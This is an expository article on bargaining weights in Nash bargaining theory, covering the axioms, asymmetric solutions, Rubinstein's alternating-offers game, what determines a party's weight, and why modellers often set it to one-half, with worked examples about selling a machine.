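# Bargaining weights: what they measure, why they are often set to one-half, and how they are estimated

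## What is a bargaining weight?

A bargaining weight is a number between zero and one that economists use in a model of negotiation to set how two sides share the gain from a deal. The two sides may be negotiating a wage, the price an insurer pays a hospital, or the fee a cable company pays for a television channel. The formal theory began with the mathematician John Nash in the early 1950s (Osborne and Rubinstein 1990, *Bargaining and markets*).

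Suppose a seller can make a machine for 40 and a buyer would get 100 worth of use from it. If they cannot agree on a price, the machine isn't made and each gains zero. At a price p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − p. The two gains always add up to 60, and any price between 40 and 100 leaves both better off than no deal. Requiring that both benefit therefore rules out prices of 30 and 110, but it gives no reason to prefer 55 to 90.

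The set of feasible agreements is every pair of payoffs the two parties could reach together. Here, that means all the ways of dividing 60, including wasteful ones that lose some of it. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if they don't reach an agreement, which is zero for both. The surplus is the total gain from agreeing, compared with the disagreement payoffs, so it is 60. An outside option is an alternative that a party can choose by leaving the negotiation, such as buying a different machine from someone else. Its payoff may differ from the disagreement payoff. For workers on strike, the disagreement payoff is strike pay, while an outside option is a job at another firm, which they can take only by giving up on this one.

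The description leaves out everything else about the negotiation, including who makes the first offer, who is in a hurry and who negotiates for a living. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and the same disagreement payoffs count as the same problem, however different they are physically, and that critics have objected to this. If the omitted details affect the price, they can be represented only in the weight.

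### Nash's axioms

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash imagined two highly rational people who fully know each other's tastes and are "equal in bargaining skill". He listed conditions (axioms) that a sensible outcome should meet and looked for a rule that met them all, rather than describing the two people's offers and counter-offers.

One condition is efficiency, which means the parties do not settle on an agreement if another would make both better off. Another is that the units of utility do not affect which agreement they reach. Utility is a numerical scale for a person's preferences, and doubling every number on it leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter goods such as a book and a pen, and the solution gives Bill a utility gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. This does not mean Bill did better, because tripling all of Jack's numbers would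 represent his preferences equally well.

The independence condition has caused more argument. Suppose the buyer and seller would settle on 70 when every price is open to them, and a regulator then bans prices above 80. Independence requires that they still settle on 70, since the ban removed only prices they were not going to choose. Kıbrıs calls it controversial to treat the lost alternatives as irrelevant. Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule in 1975 that divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could gain. The ban lowers the most the seller could gain from 60 to 40, so under that rule the price drops to 64.

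The final condition is symmetry, which requires that two parties in mirror-image positions get the same payoff. Nash defended this condition as an expression of equal bargaining skill, a defence that needs closer examination later.

Only one rule satisfies all four conditions. It selects the agreement that maximises the Nash product, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' payoffs and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. In the machine trade, the product is largest at a price of 70, where it is 30 × 30 = 900. It is 20 × 40 = 800 at a price of 60 and 50 × 10 = 500 at a price of 90.

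The proof starts by setting both disagreement payoffs to zero and rescaling the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product of payoffs is at (1, 1). No feasible agreement can now have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could mix it with (1, 1) by a lottery, and a small enough chance of that agreement would yield a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric set bounded by the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution on that larger set. Because (1, 1) is also in the original set, independence makes it the solution there too.

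### Dropping symmetry

Symmetry enters that argument at a single step, where it selects the midpoint of the line. Without it, some other point on the line could serve equally well, and the result is a whole family of rules. Each maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^β (u₂ − d₂)^(1−β)

for some value of β. Here party 1 is the seller, β is the seller's bargaining weight and 1 − β is the buyer's. At β = 1/2 the formula picks the same agreement as Nash's.

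In *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, Harsanyi and Selten (1972) extended the theory to bargainers who lack full information about each other, and arrived at a generalised Nash product. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, credit Harsanyi and Selten with proposing the asymmetric solutions and first deriving them from axioms. Kalai (1977) gave a much simpler derivation in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*. He dropped Nash's symmetry axiom, kept the others, and characterised every solution that satisfies them.

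Kalai also showed that unequal weights can come from equal ones by copying the players. If two people on the seller's side each gain whatever the seller gains, and they face a single buyer, the product in the symmetric formula becomes u₁ × u₁ × u₂. This ranks agreements exactly as weights of 2/3 and 1/3 do, so the machine sells for 80.

The axioms do not determine β. Qin, Shi and Tan (2009), in *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution*, show that it has to be added by setting β equal to the seller's share in one simple problem. In that problem, the two parties divide one unit, their payoffs add up to one, and both get zero if they fail to agree. The remaining axioms carry β over to every other problem. Strictly, the weight is just a share in a standard division. Qin and colleagues trace the interpretation of β as "bargaining power", which is not part of the mathematics,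 to a 1959 book by Martin Shubik.

Anbarci and Sun interpret the weight more concretely, using a lottery in which the seller dictates the terms with probability β and the buyer dictates them otherwise. They require that bargaining leave each party at least as well off as this lottery would. Together with independence, this requirement singles out the solution with weight β. In the machine example, the seller would set a price of 100 and the buyer a price of 40, so with β = 0.3 the average price is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58.

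### The rule for splitting money

The formula also gives 58 directly. Suppose both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average amount of money they get, and suppose they can move money between them freely. Call the surplus S and the seller's gain over disagreement x, which leaves S − x for the buyer. The task is to maximise x^β (S − x)^(1−β). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

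β/x = (1 − β)/(S − x), and so x = βS.

Each party gets its disagreement payoff plus its weight times the surplus. For the machine the price is 40 + 60β: 70 at β = 1/2, 58 at β = 0.3, and 100 if the seller has all the weight. Lee, Whinston and Yurukoglu (2021), in *Structural empirical analysis of contracting in vertical markets*, derive the same division for a supplier and a retailer who can add a lump-sum payment to their contract. (Their letter b is the buyer's weight, so β here is their 1 − b.)

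Both assumptions affect the weight an analyst infers. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the country's tariff on imports from the Union, on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal weights and two risk-neutral sides, the tariff is 1/2. If the country is instead risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 1/3 even though the weights are still equal. An analyst who assumed the country was risk-neutral would infer from this result that its weight was 1/3.

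The other assumption fails whenever a contract contains only a price per unit, as in most of the applied work on supply chains. Lee and colleagues analyse a manufacturer who sells to a retailer at a negotiated wholesale price, after which the retailer sets the shop price. Suppose the manufacturer's unit cost is 40, the retailer has no other costs, and customers buy 100 − r units at a shop price of r. At β = 1/2, the wholesale price is 55 and the shop price is 77.5. The firms' joint profit is about 844, of which the manufacturer gets 40% rather than half. Joint profit would be 900 if the retailer held all the weight and 675 if the manufacturer did. A higher wholesale price raises the shop price and reduces sales, so the weight here affects the size of the joint profit as well as its division.

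### Weight and bargaining power

Now suppose the buyer of the machine can get 20 from another source if there is no deal, so that the buyer's disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 20. The surplus shrinks to 40. At β = 1/2 the seller gets 20, the buyer gets 20 + 20 = 40, and the price falls from 70 to 60. The buyer has gained bargaining power in the everyday sense, which covers everything that helps a party get better terms, but the bargaining weight is still 1/2.

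The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. A price of 58 is consistent with a seller who has a weight of 0.3 and faces a buyer with no alternative, but also with a seller who has a weight of one-half and faces a buyer whose disagreement payoff is 24. Anyone who sees only the price, the cost and the buyer's value cannot tell which case applies.

It also matters whether the buyer's alternative is a disagreement payoff or only an outside option, meaning one the buyer can get only by walking out. Under the outside option principle, such an alternative sets a minimum on what a party receives. If the negotiation already gives that party more, the alternative has no effect, because the threat to leave is not credible. If the alternative is worth more than the party would otherwise get, the other side has to match it but not exceed it. With β = 1/2, the machine's price works out as follows.

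| Worth of the buyer's alternative | Price if it is the disagreement payoff | Price if it is only an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 60 | 70 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 |

The principle holds less generally than the table suggests. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers, one of whom values the good more highly. For the machine, the principle implies that a second buyer with a value of 60 leaves the price at 70, while a second buyer with a value of 85 raises it to 85. Abreu and Manea find that the principle holds if the players' strategies depend only on the current state of the bargaining. If strategies can also depend on the history of offers, very patient players can agree on any price from 70 to 100, and costly delay is possible.

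### Many negotiations at once

Firms rarely bargain in isolated pairs, and much of the evidence on weights comes from a model called Nash-in-Nash, which Lee and colleagues credit to a 1988 paper by Horn and Wolinsky. For example, suppose a supplier sells through two competing retailers, A and B. Each supplier–retailer pair reaches its own Nash solution, with its own weight, taking the other pair's contract as given. If the supplier earns a margin of 6 on every unit and each retailer sells 10 units, the supplier earns 120. If the talks with A failed, 4 of A's 10 customers would buy the product at B instead. B's contract would stay the same, so the supplier would sell 14 units there and earn 84. That 84 is the supplier's disagreement payoff in the talks with A, so it gains 36 from a deal with A, less than the 60 it earns on A's sales. Retailer A's disagreement payoff is whatever it would earn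 from selling other products. The talks with B work the same way, and in equilibrium neither supplier–retailer pair would want to change its terms given the other pair's.

One way to justify the model is to suppose that each firm sends a separate agent to each negotiation, and that these agents cannot coordinate once talks begin. That is a strong assumption, and Lee and colleagues give an example where the model goes wrong. Two manufacturers make an identical good and bargain with a single retailer, with all weights at one-half. The retailer should be able to play them off against each other and keep the whole profit. Yet if contracts fix a quantity and a lump-sum payment, there is a Nash-in-Nash equilibrium in which the retailer buys everything from one manufacturer and gives it half the profit. The other manufacturer would be willing to supply the good for less, but the model doesn't allow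 it to make that offer. Ho and Lee fixed this in 2019 by letting a firm threaten to replace its partner with one it is not currently dealing with. In their version the retailer keeps the whole profit, even though the weights are still one-half.

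## What makes one party's weight larger?

Nash's axioms leave β open, so the reason one party's weight is larger has to come from outside them. Economists long attributed such differences to "bargaining ability", and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, thought the outcome would depend on psychological traits that their theory left out. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a more definite approach, in which the theorist specifies who can make offers and when, works out how two rational people would play that game, and finds the β that gives the same agreement. The weight then represents some feature of the players or the rules, and which feature depends on the game.

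### Patience

Ariel Rubinstein solved the best-known of these games in 1982. A seller and a buyer have a surplus of 1 to divide. The seller proposes a division, and if the buyer refuses, the buyer makes a counter-offer after a delay. They keep taking turns until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. A share that arrives one round later is worth only δ₁ times as much to the seller and δ₂ times as much to the buyer. These discount factors lie between 0 and 1, and a more patient person has a higher one.

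The seller could threaten never to accept less than 90%, but Rubinstein's solution (a subgame-perfect equilibrium) allows only threats that a player would want to carry out when the time came. An offer therefore has to match what the other side could get by refusing it, and need not do better. Let x be the seller's share when the seller proposes, and y the seller's share when the buyer proposes. Then

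1 − x = δ₂(1 − y) and y = δ₁x.

At these values the buyer is just willing to accept x and the seller is just willing to accept y. Substituting for y gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Avner Shaked and John Sutton gave a short proof that no other equilibrium exists. Let m be the least the seller could get in any equilibrium when proposing first, and M the most the buyer could get when proposing first. The buyer accepts anything above δ₂M, so m is at least 1 − δ₂M. The seller can always refuse and wait, which is worth at least δ₁m, so M is at most 1 − δ₁m. Together, these bounds imply that m is at least x, and the same steps with the roles reversed show that the seller cannot get more than x. The players agree on the first offer, and the split depends on how much each would lose by waiting.

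Going first is an advantage in this game, but it fades as offers become more frequent. If τ is the time between offers and r₁ and r₂ are the two discount rates, then δ₁ = e^(−r₁τ) and δ₂ = e^(−r₂τ). For small τ, 1 − δ₁ is close to r₁τ and 1 − δ₂ is close to r₂τ, so x approaches

r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

Suppose the seller of the machine discounts at 5% a year and the buyer at 10%. With one offer a year, the seller gets 68.3% of the surplus if the seller makes the first offer and 65.0% if the buyer does. With one offer a month, the figures are 66.8% and 66.5%. As the time between offers shrinks toward zero, the seller's share approaches two-thirds, which is the seller's bargaining weight, and the price of the machine approaches 80.

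Only the ratio of the two rates matters here. Rates of 0.5% and 1% also give the seller two-thirds, even though a few weeks of delay would then cost either side almost nothing. It is hard to believe that such a small cost would settle a real negotiation if anything else were at stake. The result also depends on delay costing each party a percentage of its gain. If each party instead loses a fixed sum per round, and the seller's sum is even slightly smaller, the seller takes the whole surplus. If the two sums are equal and small, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the parties reject offers before agreeing. The smallest unit of money matters too. If the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents and share a discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice, because they think people usually distinguish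 amounts of money more finely than degrees of patience.

In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) ran an experiment in which subjects exchanged offers quickly, but each round of disagreement delayed payment by a week or a month. Random assignment gave the subjects different time preferences, and the experiment showed that patience was a significant source of bargaining power.

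Anbarci and Sun point out that economists who model job search or money often cite this result about patience to justify unequal weights, while assuming that everybody discounts the future at the same rate. Under that assumption, the result gives each side a weight of one-half, so the unequal weights in those models need some other explanation.

Replying slowly lowers a party's weight, just as impatience does. A buyer who refuses an offer has to wait until the counter-offer is ready, so δ₂ should cover the buyer's response time, τ₂, and δ₁ the seller's, τ₁. The limit of the seller's weight becomes r₂τ₂/(r₁τ₁ + r₂τ₂). If both discount at the same rate, but the seller replies in one day and the buyer needs three days to get approval from head office, the seller's weight is three-quarters.

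### The right to make offers

If only the seller can make offers, the seller asks 100 for the machine and the buyer can take it or leave it. The seller's weight is then one. A less extreme rule lets chance decide who makes each offer. Suppose the seller proposes with probability π in every round, and after each refusal the talks continue with probability δ and otherwise collapse, leaving both with nothing. Let V be the share the seller expects before knowing who will propose. A seller who proposes has to leave the buyer δ(1 − V), and a buyer who proposes has to leave the seller δV. So

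V = π[1 − δ(1 − V)] + (1 − π)δV,

and this simplifies to V = π. The seller's expected share equals the chance of making the offer, however large the risk of collapse. That risk affects only how much it matters who happens to be chosen. With π = 0.3 and a 10% chance of collapse, the machine sells for 62.20 if the seller proposes and 56.20 if the buyer does, which averages 58. As the chance of collapse shrinks, both prices approach 58.

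Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2010), in *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution*, prove a much more general result for any number of players, all of whom must consent, when the chance of proposing depends on who proposed last. As the risk of collapse approaches zero, each player's weight approaches the fraction of rounds in which that player would propose in the long run. For example, if a seller whose offer is refused proposes again with probability 0.8, and a buyer does so with probability 0.6, the seller would make two-thirds of the offers in the long run and therefore has a weight of two-thirds, whoever proposes first. If players take turns in a fixed order, they all have the same weight.

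Britz and colleagues consider only strategies that ignore the history of earlier offers. Some restriction of this kind is hard to avoid with more than two players. In an example by Shaked, three players take turns proposing, and without such a restriction, any division of the surplus can be an equilibrium if their common discount factor is at least one-half.

This reading of the weight makes most sense where a procedure controls the agenda, as in a committee whose chair puts forward the motions. In most commercial negotiations either side can make an offer at any moment, so it is unclear what an analyst would count to measure π. Without a rule that determines who proposes, "the seller proposes 70% of the time" only restates that the seller's weight is 0.7. A game by Carlsson that Britz and colleagues describe has a similar weakness. Two players make simultaneous demands with small errors,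 and a fixed rule divides any money they leave unclaimed. The weights come from that rule, so the model replaces one assumed division with another.

### What belongs in the weight

Parties also settle because talks might collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a game in which the parties lose from delay with one in which each refusal risks a breakdown. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, both games lead to a Nash solution if the analyst chooses utilities and disagreement payoffs that match the kind of pressure.

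The Nash product can be derived from the breakdown game, in which the parties take turns making offers and each refusal ends the talks with probability p. Each party's gain under the other's offer is then 1 − p times its gain under its own offer. The Nash product, which is the two parties' gains multiplied together, is therefore the same for both offers. The offers lie on either side of the agreement that maximizes this product, and they approach it as p shrinks. The weights are equal because p is the same for both parties, and each party's disagreement payoff is what it gets after a breakdown.

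In most negotiations both pressures are present. If talks collapse at a rate of λ a year, Binmore and colleagues show that the weights are proportional to 1/(λ + r₁) and 1/(λ + r₂), so

β = (λ + r₂)/(2λ + r₁ + r₂).

If the seller's annual discount rate is 5% and the buyer's is 10%, the seller's weight is 0.67 when talks never collapse. It falls to 0.57 if the breakdown rate, λ, is 0.1 per year, and to 0.51 if λ is 1, an average of one collapse per year of talking. Differences in patience therefore make the weights clearly unequal only when the breakdown rate is low compared with the discount rates. I would not expect it to be that low in a takeover negotiation that could fail any week.

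If the parties disagree about the risk of breakdown, that also affects the weight. Suppose neither party discounts for delay, but the seller thinks each refusal carries a 1% risk of breakdown and the buyer thinks the risk is 2%. The formula for patience then applies with 0.99 and 0.98 in place of the discount factors, and the seller gets 67% of the surplus. This assumes that each party knows the other's estimate and doesn't revise its own in response.

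Other differences between the parties belong elsewhere in the model:

| Difference between the parties | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Discount rates, when delay is the main cost | Weight |
| Time taken to reply, when delay is the main cost | Weight |
| Beliefs about the chance of breakdown | Weight |
| Attitudes to risk, when breakdown is the main danger | Utility functions |
| Income while the dispute lasts | Disagreement payoff |
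| Payoff after a breakdown, when breakdown is the main danger | Disagreement payoff |
| A deal available elsewhere | Outside option, which sets a minimum |

Putting a factor in the wrong part of the model distorts the estimated weight. Suppose a worker produces 100 a day for a firm, gets 20 a day in strike pay during a dispute, and could earn 50 a day in another job, while the firm earns nothing during a strike. With equal weights, the wage is 20 plus half of the remaining 80, or 60, and the other job has no effect because it pays less than 60. Binmore and colleagues note that models of wage negotiations commonly use pay in the outside job as the disagreement payoff. An analyst who did so here would calculate a surplus of 50, see the worker gain only 10 of it, and conclude that the worker's weight was 0.2 instead of 0.5.

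### Group size

Kalai's copying argument, in which two sellers facing one buyer together had a weight of two-thirds, accounts for all the asymmetric solutions. With m copies of the seller and n of the buyer, the seller's side has a weight of m/(m + n), and m and n can be chosen to bring this fraction as close as desired to any β between zero and one.

Larger groups do not always have larger weights. The argument counts every copy as a separate player who must consent to the deal. If two co-owners of the machine each have a veto and share the proceeds, the symmetric three-person solution gives each person 20, so the owners get 40 between them and the price is 80. If they appoint one agent who bargains as a single player, the price falls to 70. Joining forces lowers their combined weight, although people usually expect a merger or a union to raise it. When joining forces does help, it may do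 so by worsening the other side's disagreement payoff. For example, a firm can replace one striking worker more easily than all of them.

Harsanyi and Selten's original weights had a related meaning. In their problem, a player may be one of several types, and each type's weight is the probability that the other player assigns to it. Suppose the buyer thinks the machine costs the seller 40 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.3. If both types of seller behave alike, the price maximises

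(p − 40)^0.7 (p − 60)^0.3 (100 − p),

which gives 75. The seller's two weights add up to one, and the buyer's weight is also one, so neither side has an advantage in total weight. These weights describe what the buyer doesn't know about the seller.

### Confidence

The players in all these games can work out where the talks will end. Dias and Vetschera (2022), in *Two-party Bargaining Processes Based on Subjective Expectations*, drop that assumption. In their model, a seller and a buyer each have a current offer and a guess about where between the two offers they will settle. A party with a confidence of 1 expects to get its own offer, and a party with a confidence near 0 expects to end up close to the other side's. During a stalemate, the risk that the talks collapse rises until one party prefers to concede.

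Suppose the seller of the machine asks 90 and the buyer offers 50. The seller would gain 10 by accepting. With a confidence of 0.8, the seller expects to gain 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 by holding out, and will hold out until the risk of collapse reaches 32/42, or 76%. The buyer would also gain 10 by accepting but, with a confidence of 0.4, expects to gain only 26 by holding out, and will do so only until the risk reaches 16/26, or 62%. The buyer therefore makes the next concession.

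Repeating this step leads to the asymmetric Nash solution, with the two confidence levels as exponents. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, prove that only the ratio of the levels matters. If the seller's confidence is 0.8 and the buyer's is 0.4, the seller's weight is two-thirds, the same as it would be with 0.4 and 0.2. The proof that the process reaches this solution assumes concave utility functions, meaning that an extra unit of money is never worth more to someone than the unit before it.

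Without that condition, the process can fail to reach the asymmetric Nash solution. Dias and Vetschera simulated 100,000 pairs of utility functions that were not necessarily concave. When one party had a confidence of 0.95 and the other 0.35, about 15% of the negotiations ended at a different outcome. Greater confidence was still an advantage. At those levels, a more confident seller got on average 21% more utility than under the symmetric solution, and a less confident seller got 25% less.

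The model's weakness is that it treats confidence as fixed. A seller who expects to get most of what they ask for still expects it after repeated concessions. The model may suit a single short negotiation between strangers better than negotiations between a hospital and an insurer, who meet every few years and know how the last round went.

### Risk aversion

The tariff example from Kıbrıs shows why risk aversion can be mistaken for a smaller weight. The country is risk-averse, with utility √x, and the Union is risk-neutral, with utility 1 − x. The symmetric solution maximises √x(1 − x). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(2x) = 1/(1 − x), so x = 1/3. If both parties were risk-neutral, with weights of one-third for the country and two-thirds for the Union, the solution would maximise x^(1/3)(1 − x)^(2/3). This is √x(1 − x) raised to the power 2/3, so it ranks every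 division in the same order and gives the same solution.

An equal split doesn't prove that the parties have equal weights, because a larger weight can offset risk aversion. If the risk-averse party has a true weight of two-thirds, for example, both exponents become one-third and the parties split the money equally.

When delay is the main cost, the distinction between utility and weight is partly a matter of convention. Suppose someone values a share x at time t at √x · e^(−0.05t). Squaring this gives x · e^(−0.10t), which ranks all combinations of money and time in the same order. Square-root utility with a discount rate of 5% therefore describes the same preferences as linear utility with a rate of 10%. Binmore and colleagues point out that one can always rescale the utilities so that both parties have the same discount factor, and the symmetric solution then applies. When breakdown is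 the main danger, one can't rescale this way, because the utilities have to match the parties' choices between gambles, and squaring them would change those choices.

When the result of failing to agree is uncertain, as in a lawsuit, a party's beliefs can have the same effect on bargaining as its risk preferences. Suppose a plaintiff would win either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. A plaintiff who knows the odds and has square-root utility would accept as little as 25. So would a risk-neutral plaintiff who wrongly thinks the chance of winning is only 25%. Because their lowest acceptable offers are the same, Dickinson's experiment in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* measured beliefs and risk preferences separately.

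### Money shares and welfare weights

Economists also use "weight" for the importance of each person's utility in a weighted sum. At any efficient agreement on a convex set of payoffs, there are welfare weights, also called Pareto weights, for which that agreement gives the largest possible sum. They differ from bargaining weights. The asymmetric Nash solution maximises β log(u₁ − d₁) + (1 − β) log(u₂ − d₂), and near the solution a small change in u₁ adds to this at the rate β/(u₁ − d₁). The welfare weights are therefore proportional to

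β/(u₁ − d₁) and (1 − β)/(u₂ − d₂).

In the tariff example, the country's bargaining weight is 0.50 and its share is 0.33. Its utility gain is √(1/3), or about 0.58, and the Union's is 0.67, so the country's welfare weight is 0.54 when the two welfare weights are scaled to sum to one. Multiplying the country's utility scale by ten would reduce its welfare weight to 0.10 but would not change its bargaining weight or share.

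When both parties are risk-neutral and can transfer money freely, the seller gains βS and the buyer gains (1 − β)S. Both welfare weights are then proportional to 1/S, so they are equal for any β, even when the seller takes 90% of the surplus.

In *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining*, Matveenko credits Lloyd Shapley's 1969 work with using such weights to link the Nash solution to two ideas of fairness. With equal bargaining weights, the agreement that maximises the weighted sum of gains also makes the two weighted gains equal. In the tariff example, both are 0.31. The gains are equal only after the rescaling, so their equality gives no independent reason to call the agreement fair.

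### Power in conflict

All of these accounts keep the weight separate from the disagreement payoff. In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics object that whatever makes a party strong in an open conflict should also make it strong in dividing the gains from avoiding one.

In an example from Esteban and Sákovics, two siblings have an inheritance of 10 euros to divide. A legal fight would waste 7 euros and leave 2 for the stronger sibling and 1 for the weaker. The symmetric Nash solution treats 2 and 1 as the disagreement payoffs and divides the other 7 equally, so the siblings get 5.50 and 4.50. Under Esteban and Sákovics's approach, the siblings first agree on 2 and 1, since neither would accept less. A fight over the remaining 7 would again give the stronger sibling twice as much as the weaker, so they can agree to divide part of it in the same proportion. Repeating this until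 nothing remains gives them 6.67 and 3.33.

If the parties are dividing a fixed sum and a fight always yields payoffs in the same proportions, this is the asymmetric Nash solution with weights in the ratio of the disagreement payoffs. Here the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the party with the larger weight gets 2 + (2/3) × 7 ≈ 6.67. The result matches Rubinstein's limit only if the disagreement payoffs are in the ratio r₂ to r₁.

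Their best argument concerns very destructive conflicts. Suppose a fight would waste 9.70 of the 10 euros and leave the siblings with 0.20 and 0.10. The symmetric solution then gives them 5.05 and 4.95, so the stronger sibling's advantage almost vanishes because fighting has become more wasteful. Their rule keeps the split at two to one. A defender of the symmetric solution could reply that the nearly equal split is right, since a sibling who would get only 20 cents from a fight can't make much of a threat.

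The step-by-step argument also needs each partial agreement to hold even if the siblings go on to fight about the rest. If a lawsuit would reopen the whole inheritance, they cannot treat the first 3 euros as settled. Esteban and Sákovics acknowledge that their main assumptions don't cover a buyer who simply walks to the next stall. They don't cover the machine trade either, because both sides get zero without a deal and so there is no ratio to use.

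The choice between the two views affects predictions. If the stronger sibling loses the better lawyer and a fight would now leave each sibling with 1.50, both rules give an equal split. The stronger sibling loses 0.50 under the symmetric solution but 1.67 under the rival rule, because under that rule the weight changes along with the disagreement payoff. A model that holds β fixed while disagreement payoffs change omits the effect of the change in weight.

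### Several sources at once

Real negotiators may differ in patience, in control of the agenda and in much else at the same time. If the seller makes each offer with probability π and the two sides also have different discount rates, the earlier steps give, as offers become frequent,

β = (π/r₁)/[π/r₁ + (1 − π)/r₂].

One value of β fits endless combinations of π, r₁ and r₂. Whether an analyst needs to know which is the right one depends on the use. To describe how the parties divide the surplus today, β is enough. To predict the effect of a new rule, the analyst needs to know whether the rule changes whatever produced β. Consider three markets for the machine, and a law that gives buyers the right to make half of all offers:

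| Seller's chance of proposing | Seller's discount rate | Buyer's discount rate | Price before the law | Price after the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5% | 10% | 80 | 80 |
| 2/3 | 5% | 5% | 80 | 70 |
| 4/5 | 10% | 5% | 80 | 60 |

Before the law, the seller's weight is two-thirds in every market. An analyst could not predict which of the three prices to expect after it from sales at 80, however many there were.

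## Why is the weight so often set to one-half, and is that justified?

Modellers usually choose one-half when both sides need to gain from a deal but the negotiation is not what they are studying. According to Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), modellers let one party make a take-it-or-leave-it offer if the division doesn't matter to their question. If both parties need part of the surplus, for example so that each has a reason to invest in the relationship, modellers split it 50-50, and many cite Nash or Rubinstein in support.

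Applied papers often justify equal weights in a sentence or two. Alberto Trejos and Randall Wright used the symmetric solution in a 1995 model of money. In a passage quoted by Anbarci and Sun, they said it can be thought of as either Nash's axiomatic solution or the limit of Rubinstein's game. They added that the details of the game can change the result. Other early search models also used equal weights, while the later ones that Anbarci and Sun list allow unequal weights. *Co-Investment with Payoff-Sharing Mechanism for Cooperative Decision-Making in Network Design Games* (He, Censi and colleagues, 2025) studies how Zurich and Winterthur could share the gains from investing together in public transport. It uses equal weights to represent "symmetric bargaining power" and compares them with unequal ones.

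A modeller who cites Nash or Rubinstein also takes on their assumptions, and these may not hold for the parties in the model.

### Symmetry

In 1950, Nash interpreted symmetry as equal bargaining skill. If this interpretation is right, a weight of one-half is correct for two equally skilled negotiators, but a modeller who knows nothing about the negotiators has no grounds for using it.

Three years later, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) changed his mind and called it a mistake to equate symmetry with equal bargaining ability. Symmetry requires only that any difference affecting the outcome appear in the game's mathematical description, as a difference in the players' strategies or utilities. Rational players who know everything about each other can't trick each other, so skill at haggling gives neither an advantage. This is a better defence of one-half, because if a complete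 description shows no difference between two players, nothing is left that could favour either.

But the model has to describe the negotiation completely. In a passage that Anbarci and Sun quote, Nash wrote that a formal model of negotiation must let each player use "all the essential strength of his position". Applied models rarely come close. They typically include costs, values and disagreement payoffs, but not who can make offers or how much each side loses by waiting. With frequent offers, the machine sells for 80 if the buyer discounts at twice the seller's rate and for 70 if the rates are equal. A model without discount rates predicts 70 in both cases. The modeller could follow Nash's principle by adding the discount rates and solving the larger game, but that is different from setting β to one-half in the smaller one.

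Schelling (1958), in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, objected to symmetry even when the players have identical rights to make and refuse offers. Suppose two players have until midnight to agree on how to divide $100. Recording an offer takes some minimum time, so each player has a last moment to start recording one. Neither can see the other's final offer before making their own. The open negotiation therefore ends in a silent game of simultaneous demands, and both players know this from the start.

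Seemingly minor rules can greatly change the outcome of the silent game. Suppose the players keep whatever they have agreed on by midnight and forfeit only the part still in dispute. In the silent game, neither player then has a reason to claim less than everything, so both get nothing. Or suppose the players must specify who gets each of 100 different objects. If one player has already proposed a list, that list has an advantage even if it is lopsided, because the players are unlikely to choose the same alternative independently.

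Schelling concluded that "rational expectations" could not justify a symmetric solution. He wanted theorists to drop the symmetry requirement and allow for both equal and unequal outcomes, not to assume asymmetry instead. His examples use unusual rules, and one could reply that $100 has an obvious midpoint, but that reply relies on what the players find obvious rather than on rationality alone.

### Support from games

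Game theory offers another defence, in which self-interested players arrive at one-half without being required to. In Rubinstein's game, this happens when the players have equal discount rates and offers are frequent. Rasmusen derives the same split from the risk of bargaining too hard.

In his basic example, the seller and the buyer simultaneously choose levels of toughness, x₁ and x₂. The talks fail with probability (x₁ + x₂)/12, and both then get nothing. Otherwise the seller gets a fraction x₁/(x₁ + x₂) of the surplus. The seller's expected fraction is therefore

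[1 − (x₁ + x₂)/12] × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) = x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁/12.

Setting the derivative with respect to x₁ to zero gives x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1/12. The buyer's condition is the same, with x₁ in the numerator. Both conditions hold only when x₁ = x₂ = 3. The talks then succeed half the time, and when they do, the machine sells for 70.

The split is equal because a player with a larger share has more to lose if the talks fail. If the seller's toughness were 4 and the buyer's 2, the seller would get two-thirds of the surplus. The seller would then gain by easing off, and the buyer by pushing harder. The equal split doesn't depend on the high failure rate. If the probability of failure is ((x₁ + x₂)/12)^k, the talks fail with probability 1/(k + 1) in equilibrium. With k = 99, they fail only 1% of the time, and the players still split the surplus equally.

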